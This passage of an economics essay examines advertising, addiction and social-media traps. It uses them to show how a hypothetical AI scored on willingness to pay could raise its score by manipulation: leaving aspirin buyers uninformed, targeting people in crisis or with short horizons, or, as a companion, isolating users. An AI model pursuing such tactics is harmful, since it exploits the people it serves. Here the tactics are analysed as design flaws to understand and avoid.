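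If so, the £18.75 in Bagwell's model is a real gain, and society loses when the monopolist doesn't run the £15 campaign. It is less clear that everyone gains. If the famous watch impresses people partly by making other watches look cheap, the owners of those other watches lose something, and a total that covers only buyers of the famous watch leaves out that loss.

Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, another comment, found a different gap that appears with more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman had assumed that the people who bought the products before the campaign were also the ones who would value them most after it. Suppose one print is for sale at £10. Tom would pay £12 for it and Una £8, so Tom buys it. A campaign then raises what Una would pay to £20 but doesn't change what Tom would pay. The price rises to £13, and Una buys the print instead.

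The seller's revenue and the price of the one print have both risen by £3, so Dixit and Norman's formula gives a gain of zero before the cost of the campaign. But by the new tastes, the print has moved from someone who values it at £12 to someone who values it at £20, which is a gain of £8. Shapiro's objection is therefore correct, and a campaign can pass a final-taste test even when it raises the price and sells nothing extra. The campaign still fails by the original tastes, because the print has moved from someone who valued it at £12 to someone who valued it at £8. The objection makes no difference in Bagwell's model, because multiplying everyone's valuation by 1.5 leaves the valuations in the same order.

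Adverts can also create demand by letting people know that a product exists. In another of Bagwell's models, each advert reaches one person at random, so some people get several and others get none. With 100 people, the first 100 adverts reach about 63 of them, and the next 100 reach only about 23 more. If people's values again range evenly up to £1 and the price is £0.50, each newly informed person brings the firm 25p on average and gets 12.5p of surplus on average. The firm ignores this surplus when it decides how many adverts to send, so it sends too few.

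Here people benefit by the tastes they had all along, because they already liked that kind of thing and didn't know they could buy it. An initial-taste score should therefore hold people's tastes fixed but let their knowledge change, or it would treat every unfamiliar product as worthless. This is hard to apply, since one advert can both inform people and make them envious, and sales figures don't show how much each effect contributed.

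### Adverts as goods and bads

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoid choosing between old and new tastes by assuming that tastes never change. In their model, people have stable preferences over combinations of products and adverts, and an advert complements a product by making it more valuable to them. The economist John Quiggin compares this to a bar that gives away salted nuts, which make customers want more beer without changing their taste in beer.

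On this account, trainers that the buyer associates with a basketball star are a better product than the same trainers without the association. An advert may be a good that people would pay for or a bad that they would pay to avoid. Becker and Murphy conclude that there may be too much or too little advertising, depending on how the adverts affect people, how competitive the market is, what happens to prices and output, and whether people buy the adverts or get them free.

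The approach is appealing for anyone designing a score because, if tastes are stable, the initial-taste, current-taste and final-taste scores are all the same, and the designer doesn't have to choose between them. Each campaign only adds a good or a bad to what people already have.

Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, argues that the model supports Galbraith in most respects. The model leaves no room for informative advertising, since it assumes that consumers are already fully informed. An advert can also complement a product by making people discontented with what they own.

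Suppose a person's wellbeing, measured in pounds, is 50 with their old shoes and would be 60 with new trainers. They would pay up to £10 for the trainers. A glamorous advert might raise their wellbeing with the trainers to 70, so they would pay up to £20. A different advert might make them embarrassed by their old shoes, lowering their wellbeing without the trainers to 40, and they would again pay up to £20.

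If the trainers cost £15, either advert leads to a sale. After the glamorous advert, the buyer ends up at 55, £5 better off than if they had never seen it. After the embarrassing advert, the buyer ends up at 45, £5 worse off. Someone who sees the embarrassing advert and can't afford the trainers ends up lower, at 40. A level score records the same £10 increase for both adverts when the buyer gets the trainers.

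Quiggin thinks that Becker and Murphy's model provides a simple test for telling the two kinds apart, which is whether people will pay to watch the adverts. Mostly they won't, and television companies have to offer them programmes in return for watching, which suggests that most adverts are bads. Billboards are worse, because they take people's attention and offer nothing in return, so Quiggin proposes taxing them. Bagwell reports that Nicholas Kaldor, of the Kaldor–Hicks test, argued similarly in 1950 that there is no reason to expect the market to supply the right amount of advertising, because firms bundle it with their products and charge nothing for it.

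This test is useful, but it only measures whether people enjoy an advert, and an enjoyable advert can still mislead them or make them dissatisfied later. Many people find adverts tedious because most are for things they don't want. But a commenter on the Crooked Timber version of Quiggin's post pointed out that glossy magazines consist almost entirely of adverts and would not sell without them.

Another reader there, Neel Krishnaswami, objected to calling Becker and Murphy allies of Galbraith. Galbraith thought that firms change people's tastes, whereas a model with stable tastes rules out manipulation. This is probably the most serious problem with using their approach to judge an AI system. If the designers assume that influence can never be manipulation, no evidence about the system's behaviour could convince them that it was manipulating anyone.

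### What sales figures can't settle

An advert can raise what a buyer would pay for new trainers by £10 either by making the trainers better or by making the buyer's old shoes worse. Sales figures can't distinguish between the two, and more sales data would only make the estimate of the £10 more precise.

Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016) faced this problem in *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets*, a study of crisps in Britain. Their unusually detailed data linked the television adverts that individuals were likely to have seen to what they bought. They could predict how a ban on crisp adverts would change sales and prices without deciding why the adverts worked, but they had to decide that to estimate whether the ban would make consumers better off.

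A ban on adverts takes away something people enjoy if they value the adverts as part of the product, but it stops them from making choices that serve them badly if the adverts merely persuade them. In the persuasive case, Dubois and colleagues calculate consumers' true benefit as the apparent benefit minus whatever value the adverts had added to the products people chose. Any effect of the ban on prices counts the same way on both views.

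The same subtraction applies to Bagwell's model. After the campaign, the 50 buyers appear to have a surplus of £18.75. The campaign added £18.75 to the value they place on their purchases, so if it only persuaded them, their true surplus is zero. If it made the product better for them, their true surplus is the full £18.75. The price is £0.75 and sales are 50 units in both cases.

A current-taste score therefore counts whatever a campaign adds to people's willingness to pay as a real benefit, which applies Fisher and McGowan's view to every campaign. Bagwell concludes from decades of studies that no single view of advertising is right in all settings, so a score that always applies the most favourable view will sometimes be badly wrong. To do better, the designers need evidence beyond sales figures, such as what people choose when they haven't seen the adverts.

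Occasionally, though, an advertising campaign does harm by any reasonable standard. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011) begins with the economist Frank Knight's complaint that markets tend "to produce wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants". Steedman then considers two traders, one of whom can use up goods to change what the other wants.

Suppose a grower has 100 apples and a neighbour has 100 nuts. Without advertising, they swap 50 apples for 50 nuts. If the grower first uses ten apples on a campaign that makes the neighbour keener on apples, they swap 38 apples for 60 nuts. The grower ends up with 52 apples and 60 nuts, more of both than without the campaign. The neighbour ends up with 38 apples and 40 nuts, less of both, and so is worse off by both the old tastes and the new ones.

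In the simplest version of Steedman's example, the neighbour always pays the full amount the apples are worth to them. Their willingness to pay for the apples they receive therefore rises from 50 nuts to 60, and the grower needs only 48 apples to achieve this, including the ten used in the campaign. A willingness-to-pay maximiser in the grower's place would record the campaign as a success if its level score counted only what the neighbour would pay for apples.

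## How far advertising raises willingness to pay in practice

Adverts for familiar products rarely come close to raising everyone's willingness to pay by half. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, measured how television adverts affected sales of 288 established American consumer brands between 2010 and 2014. They expressed the effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in a brand's present and future sales when it advertises 1% more. The median was 0.014, so a typical brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

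Firms advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so simply comparing sales under heavy and light advertising overstates the effect of the adverts. Shapiro and colleagues instead compared each store with itself over time and adjusted for seasons and national trends. They also relied on the way firms buy airtime. Firms buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, so the exact week when an advert runs in a particular city is partly chance. Without the adjustments for stores, seasons and trends, the median elasticity was about twice as high. Comparing counties on either side of a television-market boundary gave almost the same result as the main method.

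Reviews of earlier studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, perhaps partly because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Randomised experiments on American cable viewers in the 1980s, probably a better comparison, gave an average of 0.05 for established products.

The same data allow a rough conversion from sales to willingness to pay. When the median brand raised its price by 1%, it lost about 1.6% of its sales. Doubling its advertising would therefore let it charge about 0.6% more without losing sales, or 3p more on a £5 box of washing powder.

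Most brands lost money on the last adverts they bought. Assuming brands keep 30% of the retail price as profit, the median brand got back about 12 cents for each dollar it spent on a week's advertising. Only a third of brands made more money with their whole advertising schedule than they would have with no adverts. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that some managers have mistaken beliefs about advertising and that others fear for their careers if they show that it loses money.

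Doubling a campaign has a different effect from having one at all. On the curve that Shapiro and colleagues fitted, a brand with median elasticity and median advertising would eventually lose about 8% of its sales if it stopped advertising completely. This figure is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates well beyond the changes in advertising they observed.

It also matters whose willingness to pay rises. In *The impact of advertising on consumer price sensitivity in experience goods markets*, Erdem, Keane and Sun (2007) studied household purchases of toothpaste, toothbrushes, detergent and ketchup. Advertising generally raised what people would pay for a brand, and in most cases it had more effect on people undecided about buying than on those already keen. The exception among the 18 brands was Heinz ketchup, whose adverts stressed its thickness and mainly appealed to people who already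 liked thick ketchup.

A willingness-to-pay maximiser has more reason than a firm to run campaigns like Heinz's, which make keen buyers keener. The evidence from the other 17 brands may partly reflect what firms wanted their adverts to do.

### Why firms rarely know whether adverts work

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which together cost $2.8 million. In a typical retail campaign, showing someone adverts for two weeks costs 14 cents. If half of each sale is profit, the retailer earns a healthy 25% return when the adverts persuade that person to spend an extra 35 cents. But people spend an average of $7 over the period, with a standard deviation of $75. Spending varies this much because people rarely buy from a given retailer and spend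 a lot when they do.

Detecting a 35-cent effect in such noisy data takes a very large experiment. The retailer would usually detect it with 2 million people, half of whom see the adverts, but would miss it 74% of the time with 200,000. The published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A retailer with an interval that wide can't tell a 40% loss on its advertising from a 40% profit.

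Comparing people who happened to see an advert with people who didn't is much worse. If an advert costs half a cent to show and each extra sale brings $30 of profit, it breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If the people who saw it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, the comparison would exaggerate that break-even effect about 600 times.

An AI that learned from sales records without running experiments could make the same mistake. It would greatly overestimate how well its persuasion worked and spend too much on it. A system that served hundreds of millions of people and could randomly vary what each of them saw would have much less trouble. Lewis and Rao expect the largest firms to have this advantage too, because of their scale.

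### Changing the picture but not the product

One way to separate the effect of an advert's image from that of its information is to vary the presentation for people who already know the product. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues did this in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* with a South African lender that sent loan offers to 53,194 people who had borrowed from it within the previous two years. The lender randomly varied the interest rate in each letter and eight features of the presentation, such as whose photograph appeared and how many example loans the letter listed.

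About 8.5% of them applied before the deadline. Cutting the monthly interest rate by one percentage point raised that share by about 0.3 points. Showing a photograph of a woman instead of a man raised the share by nearly 0.6 points, as much as a two-point cut in the monthly rate. Listing one example loan instead of four, or not suggesting a use for the money, had about the same effect.

The lender's typical loan was 1,000 rand, usually repaid over four months, with interest charged on the full amount each month. Two percentage points a month therefore came to 80 rand. With the woman's photograph, the lender could have charged about 80 rand more and received as many applications as with the man's. A typical loan was about a third of the borrower's monthly income, so this was a serious decision for customers.

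Most of the features had no clear effect, however. A raffle for mobile phones didn't help, and neither did a comparison with competitors' rates. Shorter deadlines, a common sales tactic, reduced applications. The researchers admit they had only modest success in predicting which features would matter. With eight features tested at once, one or two may also seem to work by chance. Together, the features had a statistically significant effect on whether people obtained a loan. The evidence for an effect on applications was a little weaker, and there was no clear effect on how much people borrowed.

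I put more weight on the general finding, that presentation can matter as much as a large price cut, than on the result for the photograph.

### What pharmacists pay for aspirin

Another way to separate image from information is to look at what experts buy. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same active ingredient and dose. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) linked several years of household shopping records to surveys of people's occupations and knowledge. The average household chose a national brand for 26% of its headache remedy purchases, while pharmacists did so for only 9%.

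Pharmacists might differ from other people in income or where they shop, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people who used the same chain in the same area and quarter, and controlled for income and other characteristics. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in all five leading brands were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the shop's own brand than shoppers who could name none. Nurses knew far more about headache remedies than lawyers, despite having less education and lower pay on average.

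Chefs also bought own-brand salt, sugar and baking soda more often than the average household (77% of the time, against 60%). But across 241 food and drink categories, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2%, whereas being a doctor or pharmacist reduced it by about a quarter for health products. When experts still pay extra for a brand, they may be getting something they value, even if it's only a familiar taste.

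Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone knew as much as a pharmacist or doctor and prices stayed the same, national headache brands would lose half their profits and shoppers would gain the equivalent of 4% of headache remedy spending. These figures assume that knowing more about a tablet doesn't change how well it works. If Bayer relieves more pain because people believe in it, telling them the truth could leave them worse off.

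A willingness-to-pay maximiser that sold branded aspirin would have a reason to leave its customers uninformed. Suppose Bayer is on the shelf at $6.29 next to equivalent CVS tablets at $1.99. A customer who knows they are equivalent would pay no more than $1.99 for Bayer, while one who buys Bayer must be willing to pay at least $6.29. Explaining the equivalence to that buyer would save them $4.30 and lower the system's score by at least as much.

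The pharmacists' choices don't show how much of Bayer's premium comes from advertising. Habit, packaging and caution about medicines could all contribute, and Bronnenberg and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that knowledge matters more in heavily advertised categories. Still, the small effects that Shapiro and colleagues found for television adverts don't rule out a large change in tastes over decades. Their study counted an advert's effects for a year, and Bayer has had more than a century to become a familiar name.

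### More spending or different spending?

If adverts only move buyers from one brand to another, a system that supplies every brand gains little from them. Economists have worried for a century that much advertising does only this. Driver's *Advertising's Elusive Economic Rationale* describes rivals whose adverts cancel out, so their costs rise and their market shares stay the same. The United States spends about 2% of its national income on advertising, so the waste could be considerable.

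Whether advertising expands a market or only moves sales between brands seems to vary by product. Shapiro and colleagues found that adverts for a brand's main competitor had an average effect close to zero on the brand's sales, but the effect varied widely. Some adverts took sales from the brand, and others apparently brought new customers to both. Driver cites evidence that American adverts for antidepressants expanded the market by prompting new patients to see their doctors. In the South African experiment, people who received the more persuasive letters were no less likely to borrow from other lenders, so the extra loans probably added to their total borrowing.

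In *The Effects of Banning Advertising on Demand, Supply and Welfare*, an earlier version of the crisp study, Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2014) estimated that adverts increase the total amount of crisps people buy in Britain, weaken price competition and make people less willing to pay for healthier crisps. If the government banned the adverts, firms would cut their prices and win back some of the lost sales, but people would still buy fewer crisps overall and choose healthier ones.

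Dubois and colleagues found that the ban would leave consumers better off if the adverts merely persuade them, but worse off, despite lower prices, if they value the adverts as part of the product. A willingness-to-pay maximiser with a level score for crisps would oppose the ban either way.

Abi Rafeh, Dubois and colleagues find in *The Effects of Sin Taxes and Advertising Restrictions in a Dynamic Equilibrium* that a tax on sugary drinks reduces advertising. This makes sense if the tax reduces what firms gain from each extra sale. By the same reasoning, a system that gained more than a firm does from each extra sale would do more to persuade people to buy.

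None of these studies shows that advertising raises total spending across the economy. People who buy more crisps may buy fewer biscuits, and people who borrow today must repay later. Total spending would rise only if people saved less or earned more. But a system scored only on crisps or loans would score higher even if total spending stayed the same.

Advertising might also affect how satisfied people are with what they already have. In 2019 Chloe Michel, Michelle Sovinsky, Eugenio Proto and Andrew Oswald compared national advertising spending with surveys of roughly a million people in 27 European countries over three decades. Life satisfaction tended to fall after advertising rose, and their estimates imply that doubling a country's advertising would lower satisfaction by about 3%. They allowed for unemployment and national income, but advertising did not rise at random, so something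 else may explain part of the pattern. If the effect is real, it fits Quiggin's suggestion that adverts can work by making people discontented.

### Changing the answer without changing the want

*Coherent Arbitrariness*, a 2003 paper by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, is the best-known demonstration that mentioning a price can change what people say they would pay. They asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay that price for each of six products. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy.

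The number acted as an *anchor*, a starting figure that pulls later judgements towards it, even though it had nothing to do with the products. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average for a wireless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $16. Across the six products, students with above-average numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the others.

The students still agreed about which products were better. For example, more than 95% valued the better of two wines more highly. A designer who checked only whether each person's answers were consistent with one another would therefore have missed the distortion.

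Later experiments had more mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues repeated the test in 2010 and again found an effect, though it was weaker among people with higher cognitive ability. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. An arbitrary number can change people's answers a great deal, but not reliably.

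Anchoring also needs a different remedy from persuasion. To prevent anchoring, the designer can decide how to ask about prices and stop the system from changing the question. This would not help if an advert had changed what people want, because they would then give a higher figure no matter how carefully the designer asked.

### What a better persuader could change

Television adverts have small effects, but they are a crude tool. A firm makes one short film, buys the airtime months ahead and shows the film to whole cities, including many people who will never want the product. Shapiro and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that better targeting, timing or content would make advertising profitable. Their sample also excludes new products, about which people have more to learn and are perhaps more likely to change their minds.

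An AI system that talks to each customer could change its approach as it learns what they care about, and could test far more messages than any marketing department. Bertrand and colleagues couldn't reliably predict which features of a letter would matter, but they discovered some by trying them. A system could do the same thousands of times without a theory of persuasion. A designer therefore can't infer from past effects the most that such a system could achieve.

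Some of the limits would remain. People would still have limited money, and a rival system, if one existed, might undo the first system's persuasion. Tactics found by trial and error might also become less effective as people got used to them, just as people learn to ignore most adverts.

Knowledge also protects people, though seemingly only in the area where they have it. Knowing the ingredients of headache tablets did not make shoppers more likely to buy own-brand salt. Pharmacists can also learn about aspirin from sources other than Bayer. Someone who got both aspirin and information about it from the same system would lack that independence.

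## Habit, addiction and products people would rather did not exist

Willingness to pay measures how much better it is to have a product than to go without it, so Nadia would pay more for the bicycle when the bus service got worse. In that case, the system had to make the bus service worse, but some products make going without them worse just by becoming common or familiar.

Suppose 100 students at a college arrange their social lives in person, and each has wellbeing worth £100 a month. They all join a new free app, which makes some things easier and others more tiresome, and leaves each student's wellbeing at £100. But invitations now go out only on the app, so a student who quit while the others stayed would drop to £70.

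Each of the 100 students would pay £30 a month to keep the app, or £3,000 in total, even though nobody is better off than before it existed. If the app costs £5 a month per student to run, a level score shows a gain of £2,500 a month. A change score measured from before the app existed shows a loss of £500 a month, which is the running cost.

Asking the students about the app one at a time gives the wrong answer even if they all reply honestly. Taking it away from one student loses £30 of value and saves £5, but taking it away from all of them loses no value and saves £500.

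The system could raise its level score by another £1,000 a month by hiding event details from anyone without an account, so that a student who quit would drop to £60. Since everyone uses the app, no student would be at £60, and a survey of their wellbeing would show no harm.

### Habits that people see coming

People can also make going without a product worse for themselves by using it. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, represent this by letting past consumption affect present wellbeing:

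$$u = u(y, c, S), \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S.$$

Here $c$ is how much of the product a person uses, $y$ is everything else they consume, and $S$ is a stock that builds up with use and fades at rate $\delta$. In a harmful addiction, a bigger stock makes further use more valuable (*reinforcement*) but lowers the wellbeing a person gets from any given amount (*tolerance*).

Free coffee at an office can show how these combine. The table gives one worker's wellbeing per day, ignoring each cup's effect on later days.

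| | With coffee | Without coffee | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the habit | £11 | £10 | £1 |
| After the habit | £9 | £6 | £3 |

The habit triples what the worker would pay for a day's coffee. But the worker now has £9 a day with coffee, less than the £10 they had before they drank it.

Becker and Murphy's consumers know this from the start. They consider a product's full price, which is its shop price plus the money value of any harm it will do them later. If the coffee habit sets in after 30 days, the worker gains £30 in the first month and then loses £1 a day, so they are behind after day 60. Someone who cares equally about every day won't start, but someone who cares little about anything beyond next month may. Becker and Murphy count both as rational. Carrying on can also be rational, because 30 days of withdrawal would cost the worker £90, which would take another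 90 days to recover.

The model can also have tipping points. Someone just below one drifts back to using nothing, while someone just above it uses more and more, sometimes settling at a much higher level. Becker and Murphy think this is why few people smoke only a little. A temporary upset, such as a divorce or losing a job, can also start a lasting addiction by pushing someone past the tipping point. A system that maximised willingness to pay over several years would therefore have a reason to give out free samples, especially to people going through such an upset.

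If this theory is right, people who become addicted expected to gain overall, so a designer might see little wrong with a system that sells addictive products to well-informed adults.

### Plans that people can't keep

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, agree that smokers look ahead but doubt that they can stick to their plans. They found that smoking fell after American states passed cigarette tax rises but before the rises took effect, which would make no sense if smokers ignored the future. But people who look ahead and then give in to temptation would also react to future prices, so Gruber and Köszegi couldn't tell the two theories apart with their data.

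In their model, people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose a cigarette brings £2 of pleasure now and £3 of harm later, and a smoker counts anything later at half its value. With the cigarette in hand, smoking it is worth £2 − £1.50 = 50p. But when the smoker thinks about next week's cigarette, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so both are halved and smoking it is worth £1 − £1.50 = −50p.

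This smoker would pay 50p today to lock next week's cigarette in a box, and next week would pay 50p for the key. A willingness-to-pay maximiser could supply both and count £1 towards its total, and the smoker would still smoke a cigarette that does more harm than good.

The two theories lead to very different policies. If addiction is rational, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smokers do to others. Using standard values for a life, Gruber and Köszegi put the harm that smokers do to themselves at about $30 a pack, 100 times the estimated harm to others. They calculate that even modest inconsistency justifies a tax at least $1 a pack higher than rational addiction would.

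Becker and Murphy's model implies that people who care less about the future are more prone to harmful addictions. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others. A system that looked for the customers whose willingness to pay it could raise most cheaply might well target the same groups without being told to.

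### How much phone use is habit?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for habit and poor self-control in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. A phone app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To measure habit, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Those participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less, or 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

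Participants correctly predicted that the effect would last. They also knew about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting down early would have weakened their habit and made the money easier to earn, but they hardly did so. Their early reduction was about 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully take their habits into account. People can evidently know that they form habits and still ignore this when deciding how much to use their phones, which is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's assumption that people plan carefully.

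To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits that they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep this feature for three weeks, so like the smoker with the locked box, they were willing to pay for protection from something they also wanted.

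Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. That figure depends on their model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. Participants also got step-by-step instructions in the surveys for setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective.

In *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy paper, the same three economists put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20 billion a year for all American users. They point out that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it, and cite estimates that single platforms provide between $50 billion and $300 billion of consumer surplus a year. But such estimates generally come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to quit while everyone else stays. In the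 college example, that method would value a useless app at £30 per student.

Habit may inflate those valuations too. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. They also reported slightly higher wellbeing, by 0.09 standard deviations, which is enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

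Before the break, the median user had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Afterwards, people who had taken the break valued Facebook less than those who had not, and continued to use it less. A system with a level score would therefore score lower both during and after a customer's month off, and would have a reason to keep reminding the customer during that month of what they were missing.

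### Wanting without liking

The coffee drinker pays more because a day without coffee has become worse. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have found evidence that people might pay more even when going without has not become worse, because the brain handles wanting and enjoying separately.

Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do. In experiments in the late 1980s and 1990s, Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that deal with reward. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them by tube, but they still licked their lips normally when they tasted sugar. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and others reported that mice with unusually high dopamine ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but showed no more signs of enjoying it than ordinary mice.

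Berridge and Robinson think that repeated drug use makes the wanting system overreact to anything associated with the drug, sometimes for years, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. Evidence from people is less direct than evidence from animals, though some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble or shop compulsively. Researchers infer a rat's pleasure from its facial expressions, which are an imperfect guide. Most of the research is also about food and drugs, so assuming that phone notifications work the same way would go beyond the evidence.

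If the theory applies to a product, willingness to pay measures how much people want it, not how much they will enjoy it. Flashing lights might raise what a gambler would pay for another spin from £2 to £5 without making the spin any more fun. The score would rise by £3 even though the gambler gained nothing, and the gambler would be worse off if the craving was unpleasant.

### Joining because everyone else has

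Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured something very like the college example with real students. They write $u(1,X)$ for a person's wellbeing if they use a product that a share $X$ of other people use, and $u(0,X)$ if they don't use it. They set wellbeing at zero when nobody uses it. If the price is $p$, a user's two surpluses are:

$$\text{individual surplus} = u(1,X) - p - u(0,X),$$

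$$\text{product market surplus} = u(1,X) - p.$$

Individual surplus is how much better off a person is using a product than being left out while others use it. Product market surplus is how much better off they are using it than if it didn't exist. People are in a *product market trap* when their individual surplus is positive but their product market surplus is negative, so they choose to use a product they would rather nobody had.

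In 2023 researchers asked American college students for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. A computer would choose the actual offer, so students couldn't get more money by exaggerating. The students then said how much they would want if the researchers had also asked the other participants at their university to deactivate. Finally, the students put a value on having all the participants deactivate together.

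| Average value over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |

A level score would credit TikTok with $55 per user, although the average user would pay $24 for it not to exist. By the formulas above, being the only person without TikTok is about $79 worse than TikTok not existing. That is fairly close to the $65 that students who didn't use TikTok would pay for it not to exist.

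The result for Instagram is less clear. Only 46% of its users would pay for everyone to quit, compared with 60% for TikTok. The median Instagram user would want to be paid about $10 to accept everyone quitting.

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, so social pressure and habit can both keep people on a platform.

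*Product market traps in social media* (2026) repeats the experiment with map apps to check whether students simply enjoy voting against technology companies. On average, users wanted to keep the apps even when the alternative was for everyone to give them up, and only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without map apps.

The sample is a bigger weakness. About half the users refused to take part, and they probably liked the platforms more than those who agreed. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The campus-wide deactivation also never took place, because the researchers never recruited the required two-thirds of students at a university. Students in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance that it would go ahead at about 45%, and Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their approach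 came close to deception.

Getting most students to leave TikTok at the same time might not keep them off it. Users still wanted $39 to leave when the researchers were asking everyone else to leave too, so many would be tempted to go back. Some may even enjoy being among the few who still have access. The students are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by using the app whatever the others do, but many would be happier if nobody used it.

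A product can also change from a benefit into a trap as it grows. According to the 2026 paper, people who join a platform early usually like it for its own sake, since there is little to miss out on. Later, more and more people join to avoid being left out. A designer who found that the first thousand users were better off could therefore be wrong to assume the same of the next million.

*Status goods*, which people value partly for how they compare with others, can work in the same way. Suppose a smart coat earns its owner respect only while few people have one. Once everybody has bought one, nobody gains respect from it, but anyone without one would look shabby. In a survey of 500 Americans, Bursztyn and colleagues found that 44% of people who owned a luxury brand would prefer a world without it. Among iPhone owners, 91% would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every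 year. No money was at stake in these answers, so they are weaker evidence than the payments in the social media experiment.

Companies can profit from making non-users feel left out. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple showing texts from Android phones in green bubbles on iPhones, which may sell iPhones by embarrassing people who don't have one. A willingness-to-pay maximiser with a level score has the same incentive.

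### Needs worth acquiring

Becoming attached to things is not necessarily bad. Becker and Murphy's list of addictions includes music, religion and other people, and in their model an addiction is beneficial if past use makes a person better off later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also note that a habit can reflect learning or investment.

Here are some possible daily figures for the coffee drinker, a music lover and someone with a close friend:

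| | Before | Later, with it | Later, without it | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | £10 | £9 | £6 | £3 |
| Music | £10 | £15 | £12 | £3 |
| Friend | £10 | £12 | £9 | £3 |

A level score treats music, coffee and friendship alike. The music lover is better off than before even on a day without music, perhaps because they can hum the tunes they know. Friendship, like coffee, makes the outside option worse, because losing a friend is worse than never having met them. But most people would accept that risk. With these figures, the friendship is worth having if the friend is around more than a third of the time.

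To judge whether a product does harm, the designer has to compare people who have both the need and the product with people who have neither, because a worse outside option alone does not show harm. The coffee drinker fails this test by £1 a day, and the friend passes it by £2.

Literacy passes a social version of the same test. Being unable to read became a much bigger handicap as more people learned to read. But hardly anyone who can read would pay to live in a world without writing, whereas many of the students would pay to live in one without TikTok.

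The comparison is harder to make in practice. Asking people in advance works for adults who are considering a time limit, but a four-year-old can't judge what reading will be worth. Asking people after a break can mislead too, because a pianist who stopped for a month might also care less about playing. The lower valuations after the Facebook experiment are evidence against Facebook mainly because people also felt slightly better without it.

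Becker and Murphy assume stable tastes here too, so they can compare the £10 before learning music with the £15 after. But if learning music changes the tastes people judge it by, as in Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's work on adaptive preferences, the two figures may not be comparable.

A maximiser has a reason to spoil even a good attachment. If the friend in the table discouraged the other person from meeting anyone else, a day without the friend might be worth £5 to that person instead of £9. Their willingness to pay for the friend's company would then rise from £3 to £7, although the company was no better. An AI companion with a level score would gain from doing the same.

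## Wealth and the pull towards big spenders

A system can also raise its score without changing anyone's tastes, because the same want counts for more when a richer person has it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gives an example in his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*. Growth hormone is scarce and expensive. A poor family's child will be severely short without it, but the family can't afford it, even by borrowing against what the child might one day earn. A rich family buys the hormone for a child who will reach a normal height anyway but would like a few extra inches.

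Posner accepts that the hormone would bring more happiness to the poor family. He still says it is more valuable to the rich one, because he measures value by willingness to pay.

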